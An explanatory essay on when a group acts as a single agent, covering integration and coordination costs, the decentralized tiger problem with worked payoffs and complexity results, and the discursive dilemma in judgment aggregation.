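# When a group of agents acts as one: integration, coordination and their costs

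## What it means for many agents to act as one

A group agent is a group that acts as an agent in its own right. We often talk about companies this way. A newspaper may report that a company wants to enter a new market, even if few of its employees care about that market, and a judge may hold the company to a contract that only one employee signed. Biologists describe ant colonies in similar terms, and engineers build clusters of computers that have to respond to a customer as if they were one machine. More recently, people have asked whether teams of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and can send each other messages, can also act as one agent.

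Many groups are not agents. The passengers on a bus, for example, each want to get somewhere, but as a group they have no destination beyond the driver's route. A natural account is that a group counts as one agent only if its members are integrated, meaning that they share enough information and communicate closely enough to hold one set of beliefs and goals and act on it. This account doesn't specify how much integration is enough, or what a group gives up to achieve it.

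### The terms

An *agent* is a system that has goals and a picture of its surroundings, and acts on that picture to reach those goals. A woman who wants to catch the nine o'clock train, believes the station is twenty minutes away and leaves at half past eight is an agent. A group agent is a group that, as a whole, meets the same definition, and philosophers have added stricter criteria for when a group counts as an agent. An *aggregate* is a collection whose behaviour is only the sum of what its members would do separately. A town's use of water at breakfast is an aggregate because the households' separate use fully explains the total.

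*Coupling* is the influence of one member's state or action on another's. It is strong when small changes in one member quickly change the other. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs are strongly coupled, because the one behind has to stop almost as soon as the one in front does. Neighbours who pick up each other's taste in garden plants over the years are weakly coupled.

People can act alike because of a *shared input*, information that reaches several of them from the same source. For example, when a radio station warns of a jam, hundreds of drivers who have never met may leave the motorway at the same exit. *Communication* is information that passes from one member of a group to another, either directly, as in a phone call, or through a common store, such as a note on the fridge.

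*Integration* is the degree to which a group combines what its different members know and acts on the result. Suppose a family is planning a holiday. One parent knows the budget, the other knows which week the school closes, and their daughter knows that her passport has expired. If they book a trip that is within budget, falls in the right week and doesn't require a passport, they have integrated what they knew. If the daughter mentions her passport and her parents book flights abroad anyway, the family has communicated but integrated very little.

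The remaining two terms, coordination and cohesion, are often confused in ordinary usage. *Coordination* means that members' actions fit together on a given task, as when two people meet in a narrow corridor and each steps to their own left so that they can pass. *Cohesion* means that members stay bound over time to one set of beliefs, goals and decisions. For example, a couple has cohesion if they agree on a household budget and still keep to it years later when either of them shops alone.

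### Coordination without cohesion, and the reverse

Drivers in city traffic coordinate. At a busy junction each one slows, watches the others and takes a turn, and hundreds of cars get through without colliding. But the drivers have no joint plan, and no tie between them remains once they pass the junction. The sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, described a "social relationship" in which each person's action takes account of the others'. The lecture notes for the University of Regina's *Sociology 319* (2003) offer driving as a case that might not qualify.

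Weber might well have included the drivers. He compared a collision between two cyclists to a natural event, but he counted their attempt to avoid each other as social action, and he allowed that a relationship can be temporary. He also held that a friendship or a state exists only as long as people will probably keep acting in the way that belongs to it. We can usefully think of cohesion the same way, as the chance that the members will still act on the same decisions tomorrow. Strangers at a junction have little cohesion in this sense, because that chance is close to zero.

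A company board can have the opposite problem, in which the members are cohesive but their actions don't fit together on the task they have. Suppose five directors always agree, keep to one strategy, and do nothing until all five have approved it. A seller offers them a factory and wants an answer by Friday. One director has to arrange the loan and another has to check the building, but each waits for the others' approval before starting. They reach a unanimous yes on Monday, after the factory has been sold to someone else.

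A group can be cohesive in this sense if its members act on the same goal, even if they don't privately care about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* describes a physics graduate student who is funded because the United States wants to win the space race. The student thinks about a career and a mortgage and doesn't care about the Soviet Union, but still does the research the country is paying for. If a country can be an agent, it can have a goal that some of its members never think about.

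### Why acting alike proves little

The members of a group can all do the same thing at once without acting as one, which is easy to miss because an observer usually sees only what they do. In Weber's example, a shower begins and people along a street put up their umbrellas at the same time. Two of them standing side by side may look synchronised, but each is responding to the rain, a shared input, and not to the other. Both would still put up their umbrellas if there were a wall between them.

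The philosopher John Searle has a sharper version, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People scattered about a park run to a central shelter when it starts to rain. In a second scene, the same people make exactly the same movements as a dance troupe performing a piece set in that park. Only in the second scene are they doing something together, though a film of the two would show no difference. Searle put the difference in the dancers' intentions, since each of them runs because "we" are performing the piece. The encyclopedia's entry calls it premature to insist on an inner difference, because some philosophers understand intention primarily through action rather than as a state of mind.

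One can tell the two groups apart without settling that dispute, by seeing what happens when one of the runners trips. The other picnickers will mostly carry on to the shelter, while the dancers will slow down, cover the gap or stop. Putting a wall across the park tells us less here than it did with the umbrellas, because the dancers communicated in rehearsal and, if nothing goes wrong, might get through the whole piece without seeing each other. Cutting a link is most informative when something then happens to one member that the others need to know about.

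Agents can also be coupled without being integrated. Weber observed that being in a crowd strongly influences what people do, often without any of them orienting their actions to the others in a meaningful way. In a panic, the coupling is very strong, since one person running for the door sets off the next. But if someone at the back knows of a second exit, that knowledge doesn't reach the others, and the crowd as a whole behaves as if nobody had it.

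The members of a group may not be acting as one even if they have the same goal and know that they do. Searle imagined a graduating business school class whose members all believe in Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that people who pursue their own profit end up benefiting everyone. Each sets out to do his part in helping humanity by getting rich, and believes that the others are doing the same. Still, it would be odd to say that they help humanity together. Searle thought this was because they lack any element of cooperation. In the terms used here, they share beliefs and a goal, but nothing that one of them learns afterwards changes what the others do.

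A good collective result can mislead in the same way. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* reviews older experiments on groups, including one from 1924 in which Gordon asked people to estimate an object's weight. The average of a group's estimates was more accurate than individual estimates, and larger groups did better than smaller ones. Averaging works because random errors tend to cancel, so the members don't need to communicate. *AI-enhanced Collective Intelligence* (2024) distinguishes the "wisdom of crowds", where members hardly interact and someone aggregates their answers, from collective intelligence, where members collaborate and integrate what they know.

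### Bostrom's loose and tight collectives

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about intellects that greatly exceed the human one, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how far integration could go. One form he considered was collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. The EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* takes this definition from the book. Bostrom started from familiar collectives, and *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces his list, which runs from firms and gossip networks to countries and humankind as a whole.

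Bostrom distinguished loosely integrated collectives from tightly integrated ones. A loose one could be something like present-day humanity with a vastly larger population and the same means of communication. It would get much more done, but it would still be many separate minds. He suggested that if integration kept rising, a collective might eventually become one intellect. Ranking collectives from loose to tight does not by itself establish how integrated one must be to count as a single mind. Some researchers have since tried to measure integration numerically.

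In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) describe one way AI systems might move up the scale. People in an organisation can exchange information only slowly, so it usually has to pass up through layers of hierarchy before anyone can make a decision based on it. AI agents could communicate at far higher bandwidth, and could even be copies of a single agent with the same goals. The chief executive of a firm of such agents might almost literally talk to every employee. Genewein and colleagues think that these collectives could form coherent group agents, with goals and representations distinct from those of their members.

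They may be right, but this is a forecast about systems at or above human level. Integration also requires more than bandwidth. The family at breakfast, for example, had all the bandwidth it needed and still booked the wrong flights. Genewein and colleagues themselves leave open how much a collective of identical language models can achieve that its members could not achieve separately.

### The dispute about firms

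Firms may already be more capable than any individual, even without AI. AISafety.info, a site with introductory articles on AI risk, points out that a firm can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. AI Impacts adds that a hospital can treat many more kinds of illness than any one person working in it. This seems clearly true of work that can be divided into parts.

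The counter-reply is that much important work cannot be divided. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* argues that a company the size of Microsoft would have lost to the world champion at the board game Go in 2010, because it could have picked out its strongest player but not played far above that person's level. Robert Miles, in the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, makes the same point about the strategy game StarCraft, where a team of reasonably good players sharing one army loses to a single very good player. Speed is also limited, since no number of programmers can write an operating system in a minute. According to AISafety.info, ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity.

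Most of this is thought experiment. The one real contest Miles mentions is a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat the rest of the world cooperating over the internet, and he concedes that it was "kind of weird". The results of the experiments that AI Impacts reviews are more mixed. In 1932 Shaw gave reasoning puzzles to individuals and to groups of four, and the groups solved them much more often. Some of the advantage may have come from checking. On two problems that nobody solved, the suggestions that groups rejected were mostly wrong, and someone other than the proposer had usually rejected them. Taylor and Faust found in 1952 that pairs and groups of four both beat individuals at a version of twenty questions, but that the groups of four did no better than the pairs.

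A logic puzzle can't be divided among people the way coffee sales can. The counter-reply still goes too far if it means that groups gain nothing on undivided work, although in the twenty-questions study groups larger than two gained nothing further. One commenter on AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* argues that the right organisational structure might let many human-level minds emulate a greater one. That would be tight integration in Bostrom's sense, but smartphones and coffee shops are not evidence for it. A coffee chain can trade in thousands of places because its shops hardly need to consult each other, so a group can outperform each of its members while being far from a single mind.

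### What links cost

Links between members let a group use what its members know, but they take time and make the members less independent. *Coordination cost* is the general name for these losses and for the messages and computation a group needs to make its members work together.

Coordination takes time. In a group of *n* people where everyone talks with everyone else, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so five people make 10 pairs and fifty make 1,225. If one of the fifty is made manager and the others talk only to the manager, they need just 49 links, but everything they share has to pass through one person. Genewein and colleagues expect AI collectives to face a similar problem, with friction and communication overhead growing as the collective grows.

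A group can do some of its coordination in advance. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 5*, on the chapter of Bostrom's book about collectives, give the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, the American retail chain. An employee can step in as quickly as any individual would, but the company does no new thinking at that moment. Any intelligence in its response comes from procedures and incentives that may have taken months or years to set up, much as the dancers communicated during rehearsals. The arrangement stops working when a thief does something the procedures don't cover.

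The loss of independence is harder to see. Suppose a hundred people guess the weight of an ox, with errors of the same typical size and no common bias. If their errors are independent, the typical error of the average is a tenth of one person's. If they hear each other's guesses first, and any two errors then have a correlation of 0.25, the typical error of the average is about half of one person's, and adding a million more guessers would barely reduce it. Errors can also become correlated without any conversation, for instance if everyone has read the same mistaken article about oxen. Listening to each other can still help if one person knows more than the rest, such as a butcher who has handled the animal.

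Whether a link is worth its price therefore depends on who knows what and on how much time there is. Five questions bring this out, and they apply as well to a committee or an ant colony as to a thousand AI agents:

- What do the members share?
- What passes between them?
- What happens when the link is cut?
- Does the whole keep consistent beliefs and goals?
- What does the link cost?

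## Two agents facing one hidden danger

Two agents stand in a corridor with two closed doors. One door hides a tiger and the other a treasure, but the agents don't know which is which. Each can open either door or wait and listen. Nair, Tambe and colleagues introduced this problem in *Taming Decentralized POMDPs* (2003) by adding a second agent to an older puzzle. According to *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014), researchers have used it widely to test planning algorithms.

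The problem suits the question of integration because the agents share a single payoff, so neither selfishness nor disagreement about goals can explain a poor result. They do, however, have limited information. An agent that listens hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time, and the two agents' errors are independent. Neither can observe what the other hears or does, but each knows the other's plan, because someone worked out in advance what each will do after each signal.

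| What the agents do | Joint payoff |
|---|---|
| Both open the safe door | +20 |
| One opens the safe door, the other waits | +9 |
| Both wait | −2 |
| Both open the tiger's door | −50 |
| They open different doors | −100 |
| One opens the tiger's door, the other waits | −101 |

In the original version, the game continues after an agent opens a door, with the tiger again placed behind a random door. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) suggests that ending the game there would arguably be more natural. The calculation below covers a single decision, which the agents make after each hears one signal.

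### What a message is worth

Suppose each agent trusts what it heard and opens the other door. Both are right with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, and both are wrong with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. In the remaining 0.255 of cases they open different doors. Their expected payoff is

0.7225 × 20 + 0.0225 × (−50) + 0.255 × (−100) = 14.45 − 1.125 − 25.5 ≈ −12.2.

Nearly all the loss comes from the quarter of cases in which they open different doors. If one agent acts on its signal and the other always waits, they average 0.85 × 9 + 0.15 × (−101) = −7.5. If they agree beforehand to open the left door whatever they hear, they coordinate perfectly but meet the tiger half the time and average −15. Each agent has three possible actions after each of two signals, which gives it nine plans, so the pair has 81. Although each agent has fairly good evidence about where the treasure is, the best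 of the 81 is for both to wait, which gives −2.

Now suppose that both agents hear one common signal, say from a loudspeaker, which is also right 85% of the time. They both open the door it points to, and get

0.85 × 20 + 0.15 × (−50) = 17 − 7.5 = 9.5.

The loudspeaker is a shared input, like the rain that made people put up their umbrellas. The agents send each other nothing, and they now have less evidence because they hear one signal instead of two. They still do 11.5 better than they would by waiting, because they no longer risk opening different doors.

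Finally, give them separate signals again, but let them tell each other what they heard. If the signals agree, they open the door together, and they are right 97% of the time. If the signals disagree, the evidence cancels out and the tiger is equally likely to be behind either door, so they wait. This gives

0.7225 × 20 + 0.0225 × (−50) + 0.255 × (−2) = 14.45 − 1.125 − 0.51 ≈ 12.8.

The link therefore adds 12.8 − (−2) = 14.8 for agents with separate signals, but linked agents get only 12.8 − 9.5 = 3.3 more than they would with a common signal. An experimenter who compared linked agents only with isolated ones would attribute the full 14.8 to communication, although a loudspeaker giving both agents the same signal could have supplied 11.5 of it.

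A one-way link splits the value at the same point. Suppose agent A can tell agent B what it heard, but B can't reply. The best plan is for both to act on A's signal, even when B heard the opposite, for an average payoff of 9.5. If B waited whenever the signals disagreed, A would open a door alone with even odds of finding the tiger, and the average payoff in those cases would fall from −15 to −46. A's message is therefore worth 11.5, and a reply from B would add the remaining 3.3. Until B can reply, it does best to ignore its own evidence, an example of how links can reduce independence.

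Listening longer can partly make up for the lack of a link. If the agents listen for two more rounds, which takes 4 off their payoff, and each then goes with the majority of its three signals, each is right about 94% of the time. They then open different doors in only 11% of cases, and their net payoff is about 2. That is better than −2, but well short of the 12.8 they could have had at once by talking.

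### More agents, more ways to fail

The chance that *n* agents all act correctly on their own signals is 0.85 to the power *n*, which is 72% for two agents, 44% for five and 20% for ten. If they all act on one common signal, the chance stays at 85% however many agents there are. If five agents pool their signals and follow the majority, all five are right 97% of the time.

In the previous section, independent errors helped because averaging the guesses about the ox cancelled them. Here independence hurts unless someone combines the signals, because every extra agent that acts alone is another chance for one of them to open the wrong door.

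*Optimally Solving Simultaneous-Move Dec-POMDPs* (2024) extends the tiger problem to any number of agents and adapts the payoffs. The group loses 100 if one agent opens the tiger's door, and the loss shrinks to 50 as more agents do the same. The group also earns 20 times the fraction of agents that open the safe door. Under these payoffs, five agents would average about −35 if each followed its own signal, compared with 9.5 if they all followed a common one.

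### The general model

The tiger problem is a small example of a *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and the agents' present actions, and "partially observable" means that the agents see signals of the state and may not see the state itself. Bernstein, Givan and colleagues define the model formally in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2002). It consists of:

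- a set of states the world can be in (in the tiger problem there are two);
- a set of actions for each agent;
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and everyone's actions;
- a set of observations for each agent, and the probability of each combination of them;
- one reward for the whole team, which depends on the state and everyone's actions;
- a horizon, which is the number of steps the team will act for.

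Each agent's plan assigns an action to every sequence of observations the agent might make. The aim is to find the combination of plans with the highest expected total reward. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) still uses this model for agents that learn to communicate, except that an agent's action can also depend on the messages it has received.

The number of possible plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. In the two-step tiger problem, if the agents hear nothing before their first action, each has 27 possible plans, so the pair has 729 joint plans. With three steps the pair has about 4.8 million, and with four about 200 trillion.

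Nair and colleagues proposed improving one agent's plan while holding the others fixed, then moving on to the next agent, and stopping when no single change helps. This takes far less searching, but it can stop too early. In the version with the loudspeaker, suppose both agents start out planning to wait. An agent that changed its plan alone would average −7.5, so neither changes, and they stay at −2 although they could get 9.5 by changing together. So even agents with the same goal and the same information need to choose their plans jointly. Nair and colleagues found that their method sometimes got stuck in a similar way when they altered the payoffs, and that restarting it from random plans could get it unstuck.

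### Why planning for two is harder than planning for one

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that planning over a finite horizon is *PSPACE-complete* with one agent. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size, for instance as its square or cube. Bernstein and colleagues proved that planning is *NEXP-complete* with two or more agents, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer could solve in exponential time if it guessed correctly at every choice. Both results assume that the horizon is shorter than the number of states.

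NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas for PSPACE-complete problems this seems likely but is unproven. If an exponential-time algorithm that always guessed correctly could solve more problems than an ordinary one, as most theorists believe, then NEXP-complete problems take longer than exponential time in the worst case.

The difficulty is easiest to see in a shorter proof, which Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman published in 2000 under the same title. Imagine a square floor, a set of tile types, and rules about which types may lie next to each other. The floor can be enormous, since its width can be written as a thirty-digit number. Each of two agents learns one random position and must name a tile type for it without knowing the other's position. If the positions are the same, the tile types must match, and if the positions are neighbours, the rules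 must allow those types side by side. The top left corner must also have a particular tile type.

Because the agents can't talk, they can be sure of never failing only if they agreed on the same complete, legal tiling before the questions began, and deciding whether one exists is NEXP-complete. Similarly, people who expect to be questioned in separate rooms have to agree on details they may never be asked about. A single agent that saw both positions could just pick two tiles that fit, without planning the whole floor.

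These results concern the worst case, so they don't show that every team is hard to plan for. The single decision about the tiger, for example, took only 81 comparisons.

### When talking is free

In *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2002), Pynadath and Tambe added messages to the model and asked what happens if sending them carries no penalty and they arrive instantly and without errors. Their argument has two steps.

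The first result is that the agents can do no better than to tell each other everything they observe. Any plan that works for a team that shares less also works for a team that shares everything, because each agent can work out what it would have known with less sharing and act on that. Sharing everything may also allow a better plan.

Once the agents share everything, they all have the same history of observations at every step, so a joint plan assigns one combination of actions to each shared history. A single agent with all of the team's sensors and control of all its actions would have the same plans to choose from and earn the same rewards. This equivalence lowers the problem's complexity from NEXP-complete to PSPACE-complete. In the tiger problem, a single agent that received both agents' observations and controlled both agents' actions would earn 12.8.

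If the team's combined observations always reveal the true state, free communication further reduces the complexity of finding the best plan, to polynomial time. Communication helps when agents observe different parts of the state, but it makes no difference if every agent can see the whole state or if none can see anything.

Messages that have a price bring the NEXP-complete problem back, because the agents then also have to decide when a message is worth sending. Pynadath and Tambe examined a simple rule from an existing system called STEAM, which concerns an agent that has noticed that the team has reached its goal. It tells the others if

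(chance that they would otherwise fail to stop together) × (cost of that failure) > (cost of the message).

They found that the rule leads to too many messages across a significant range of tasks. They also treat mutual belief, where everyone knows something and knows that the others know it, as valuable only if it improves what the team does. By that standard, the link in the single tiger decision is worth at most 14.8 to the agents, or 3.3 if they could have a loudspeaker instead.

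### Acting on what everyone already knows

A team can get some of this benefit without sending any messages if its members have information in common. Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis show how in *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2012). They imagine a coordinator that sees only what all the agents know. It doesn't know their private signals, so it gives each agent a *prescription*, which is a rule for acting on its private signal, such as "open the right door if you hear the tiger on the left, and otherwise wait".

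Their opening example has two agents, each of which sees one common bit and one private bit and then chooses between two actions. Each agent has 16 possible plans, so a direct search has to compare 256 pairs. The coordinator can take each value of the common bit separately. For each value, each agent has four possible rules, which makes 16 pairs to compare, or 32 for both values. In the general case, where the agents act repeatedly and share part of their history through a common memory, the coordinator faces the planning problem of a single agent that sees only part of the world. This problem can still be very large, because each of the coordinator's actions is a whole set of rules.

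The coordinator doesn't need to exist, because every agent has the common information and can work out what the coordinator would prescribe, then follow its own part. Nayyar and colleagues prove that any plan for the coordinator has an equivalent plan for the agents with the same expected cost, and vice versa.

The tiger problem shows how far this goes. Suppose the agents hear the loudspeaker and also one private signal each, all independent and all 85% reliable, but can't talk. The best plan is for an agent to open the door that the loudspeaker indicates, unless its own signal contradicts this, in which case it waits. When the loudspeaker is right, they average

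0.7225 × 20 + 0.255 × 9 + 0.0225 × (−2) = 16.7,

and when it is wrong, they average

0.0225 × (−50) + 0.255 × (−101) + 0.7225 × (−2) ≈ −28.3.

Overall they get 0.85 × 16.7 − 0.15 × 28.3 ≈ 9.9. Without the loudspeaker they would get −2. If they could talk and go with the majority of all three signals, they would get 0.939 × 20 − 0.061 × 50 ≈ 15.7. Most of the gain comes from the common information. Without messages, the private signals add only 0.4 to what they would get from the loudspeaker alone.

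Any team that plans in advance behaves exactly like a single decision-maker that knows only what all the team's members know. This is true even of the isolated pair in the corridor. Their imaginary coordinator knows the odds and the payoffs, and therefore tells both of them to wait. Since any such team can be described as one agent in this sense, the description gives little information about how integrated the team is. A link between the members changes how much of their knowledge that one agent can use.

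### Between silence and free talk

Most real teams can communicate some of the time, or have to give something up to do so. *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) presents a model that covers everything from silence to full communication, in which the agents' actions can affect whether they can communicate later. One example is a medical evacuation in which aircraft and boats have to work together to move patients while communication is intermittent.

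An unreliable link can be worth less than a shared input. Suppose the two agents' link works 75% of the time, and both can tell when it has failed. On average they get 0.75 × 12.8 + 0.25 × (−2) ≈ 9.1, slightly less than the 9.5 from the loudspeaker. If only one of them knows the link has failed, they may do even worse, since one may open a door while the other waits.

Agents may also have to learn what to tell each other. Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, study agents that maximise their reward minus the cost of their messages. This problem is intractable in general. It becomes much easier under certain conditions on who knows what and when, though solving it still takes longer than polynomial time. The main condition is roughly that if one agent's action affects what another later observes, the second also knows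 what the first knew when it acted.

### What the model leaves out

The results about free communication depend on the agents wanting the same thing. If an agent could keep the whole treasure by opening the safe door alone, it would have a reason to lie about what it heard. The other agent would have a reason not to believe it, and the communication link might be useless. Pynadath and Tambe define a team as agents that work selflessly for a common goal, and point to a different model, the stochastic game, for agents with their own goals.

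The model also assumes a great deal of reasoning and memory. The agents in Pynadath and Tambe's version remember everything they have seen and every message they have received. They all have the same correct description of the problem and know that the others have it too. The model also assumes that someone has found the best joint plan, which for a large problem may take longer than anyone can wait. Real agents usually follow simpler rules, and two of them may simplify the same problem differently and choose different doors even after telling each other everything. The model also simply assigns a number to the burden of sending a message, which researchers have been able to measure in teams of language models.

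## A committee that votes itself into contradiction

The two agents in the corridor could solve most of their problem by telling each other what they had heard. A committee may still not arrive at one view after its members have told each other everything. Even if the members want the same thing and reason without mistakes, majority voting can leave the committee with contradictory beliefs.

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. Under the law he is liable if, and only if, two statements are both true. P is that a valid contract was in place, and Q is that he did something such a contract would forbid. The judges vote like this:

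| | P: valid contract? | Q: forbidden act? | P and Q: liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge is consistent, but if the court follows the majority on each question, it holds that there was a valid contract, that the defendant did what the contract forbade, and that he isn't liable. The example comes from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager. In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, the philosophers List and Pettit (2002) showed that this can happen to any group of three or more that votes on connected questions, and called it the discursive dilemma.

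The contradiction arises because the majority for P and the majority for Q are not the same people, and only members in both majorities vote for liability. Two majorities always share at least one member, but they needn't share more. In a committee of 101, P and Q could each pass by 51 votes to 50 while liability loses by 100 to 1.

If each judge decided P and Q by tossing a coin, 6 of the 64 possible combinations of votes would produce this contradiction, or about 9%. In a very large committee voting this way, the figure approaches 25%. Real judges hear the same evidence and agree more often than they would by chance, which should usually make contradictions rarer.

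The same contradiction can arise when the votes are months apart. In another of List and Pettit's examples, a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and in September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the party has also ruled out borrowing, and its members divide as the judges did, a majority will vote in September against the cuts that the first two decisions require.

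### The theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule than majority voting would avoid this. List and Pettit proved that no rule of a similar kind can. They consider a group of at least two people who vote on P, on Q, on "P and Q" and on its negation. Each member takes a side on every question, never accepts both a statement and its negation, and accepts whatever follows from the things they already accept. The group's views should meet the same standards. The rule that turns the members' views into the group's has to satisfy three conditions:

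- *Universal domain*: it works for every combination of views that such members could hold.
- *Anonymity*: it gives everyone equal weight, so the result stays the same if two members swap all their views.
- *Systematicity*: it treats all statements alike, so if exactly the same people accept two statements, the group accepts both or neither.

No rule satisfies all three conditions and always gives the group views that meet the standards. The judges' case shows why. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters. Under anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the court has to treat these three statements alike. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it has to accept "P and Q", because it must take a side and has rejected "not both P and Q". But accepting "P and Q" commits it to P, which it has also rejected.

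Adding members in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, extends the argument to larger odd-numbered groups because it keeps the three counts equal. In an even-numbered group, half the members can accept "P and Q" while the other half accept its negation, so the group must accept both statements or neither.

The proof doesn't depend on majority voting, so it also applies to a rule that requires two thirds of the votes or all of them. It shows that no such rule works for every combination of views the members might hold, not that committees usually contradict themselves. Systematicity is the easiest of the three conditions to doubt, and List and Pettit themselves call it demanding. A court has a good reason to treat "he is liable" differently from "there was a contract", because the law defines liability in terms of the contract and the breach.

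### Voting on the premises

The court could therefore vote only on P and Q and let the conclusion follow. It would find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. With more premises, a group voting this way can reach a conclusion that none of its members agrees with.

List and Pettit imagine three workers who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device, such as a guard against electrocution. The workers agree that the sacrifice is right if the danger is serious, the device works and they can all bear the loss.

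| | Serious danger? | Effective device? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Worker 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Worker 3 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, so premise voting commits the company to the sacrifice, which all three workers oppose. This can't happen with two premises, since the two majorities always share a member, but three premises are enough for any odd-numbered group of three or more. It can also happen with large majorities. If eleven people vote on eleven premises and each rejects a different one, every premise passes by ten votes to one and all eleven reject the conclusion.

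Cohesion lets the workers defend their decision with reasons that the group has accepted, and apply those reasons again next year. But it also requires each of them to go along with a decision they think is wrong.

Premise voting can also be more accurate than voting on the conclusion. Suppose each judge is right about each premise 85% of the time, like the agents listening for the tiger, and all their errors are independent. If the defendant really is liable, a single judge gets both premises right 72% of the time. The court finds him liable 81% of the time if it votes on the conclusion and 88% if it votes on the premises. Voting on the conclusion is slightly more accurate if there was a valid contract but no breach. It then wrongly holds him liable in 4.5% of cases, compared with 5.7% for premise voting.

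These figures assume that people vote honestly, but voting on the premises can discourage honesty. Worker 1 opposes the sacrifice because he thinks the device won't work. He is about to lose the vote on that premise, but he can still block the sacrifice by claiming that the danger isn't serious. That premise would then fail by two votes to one. Either of the other workers could block the sacrifice with a similar lie.

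Voting also combines opinions without combining the evidence behind them. In the family planning a holiday, only the daughter knew that her passport had expired. If her parents assume it is valid and the family votes on the question, she loses two to one. The family's view is then consistent but wrong.

The members also have to agree on which statements are the premises. List and Pettit point out that these aren't fixed in advance, and that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. The workers could reason backwards from their unanimous opposition to the sacrifice and conclude that at least one premise must be false, but they couldn't tell which one from the votes.

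### Fixed orders and second thoughts

A group can also settle its questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers bind later ones. This guarantees consistency, but the order can determine the result. If the three judges vote on P and then on Q, they must find the defendant liable. If they vote on P and then on liability, they accept that there was a valid contract, find him not liable, and must conclude that he did nothing forbidden. If they vote on Q and then on liability, they find him not liable and must conclude that there was no valid contract. The judges' opinions are the same in all three cases, so whoever sets the order can choose among these three sets of conclusions.

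Alternatively, the group can vote on everything, check the results, and reopen the discussion when it finds a contradiction. The court can resolve its contradiction if any one judge changes their mind about one premise and adjusts their own conclusion to match. If Judge 1 becomes convinced that the defendant did something forbidden, the court consistently finds him liable, and if Judge 3 becomes convinced that he didn't, it consistently acquits him. The judges might also learn something from each other, which they wouldn't if a rule overrode one of their votes.

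But discussion takes time and may not change anyone's mind. Someone also has to remember the earlier decisions well enough to notice the contradiction. And reconsidering is harder once others have relied on a decision, as when a party has already won votes by promising a tax cut.

Discussion can help a group avoid contradiction without producing full agreement. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) identifies a pattern of opinions, called *unidimensional alignment*, that keeps majority voting consistent. Opinions fit this pattern when the members can be lined up so that, for every statement, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, the person in the middle is always in the majority. The group's views are therefore the same as that person's, and are consistent because that person's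 are.

The three judges can't form such a line because each would have to stand at one of its two ends. Judge 1 is alone in rejecting Q, Judge 2 is alone in rejecting P, and Judge 3 is alone in accepting liability.

Another common way to avoid contradiction is to accept only what a very large majority supports. List and Pettit report that with *k* questions, any threshold above (*k* − 1)/*k* is enough. Fewer than one member in *k* can then reject each accepted statement, so at least one member accepts all of them. Since that member is consistent, the accepted statements are too. For the judges' three questions, the threshold is above two thirds, which in a court of three means unanimity. The court would accept none of the statements it voted on and would be unable to decide, like the directors who lost the factory while waiting for everyone's approval.

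A group can also give one person authority to decide for everyone. The group is then as consistent as that person, but that person may decide without using what the other members know.

### Whether the group has a mind of its own

As a group, the workers end up with a view that none of them holds, and several philosophers have taken such cases as evidence that a group can have a mind. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) argued that any group that avows purposes will face the discursive dilemma and has to resolve it by imposing reason on the collective. He called groups that do this social integrates, and considered them agents because they have goals and a picture of their surroundings, keep these consistent, and act on them.

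To meet this standard, a group must respond to its circumstances as well as hold consistent beliefs. In later work, Pettit illustrates this with a robot, which must register the details of each situation and adjust its behaviour to reach its goal. A committee whose rulebook gave the same answer every year would be consistent, but it would fall short because it wouldn't respond to changes in its situation.

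Pettit also argues that such groups are persons, because they can make up their minds and speak for themselves, the two capacities he considers central to being a person. We can engage with them much as we would with a person, for instance by asking them to keep their word or explain themselves. If an airline has promised a refund, a customer can remind it of the promise and see whether it pays, gives a reason for refusing, or gives contradictory answers from different offices. The customer can learn more about whether the airline has stable commitments this way than by watching how it operates.

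Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, asks how such a group could start. Pettit thinks a collection of people becomes an agent by committing to reason as a collective, but it is hard to see how a collection could commit to anything unless it were already an agent. A natural reply is that the individuals make the commitment, since each of the three workers can agree to abide by premise votes before the group has any views of its own.

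That reply creates a problem for Pettit because it supports an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the group is consistent only because each member intends to keep it consistent, the members' intentions may explain everything without a group mind.

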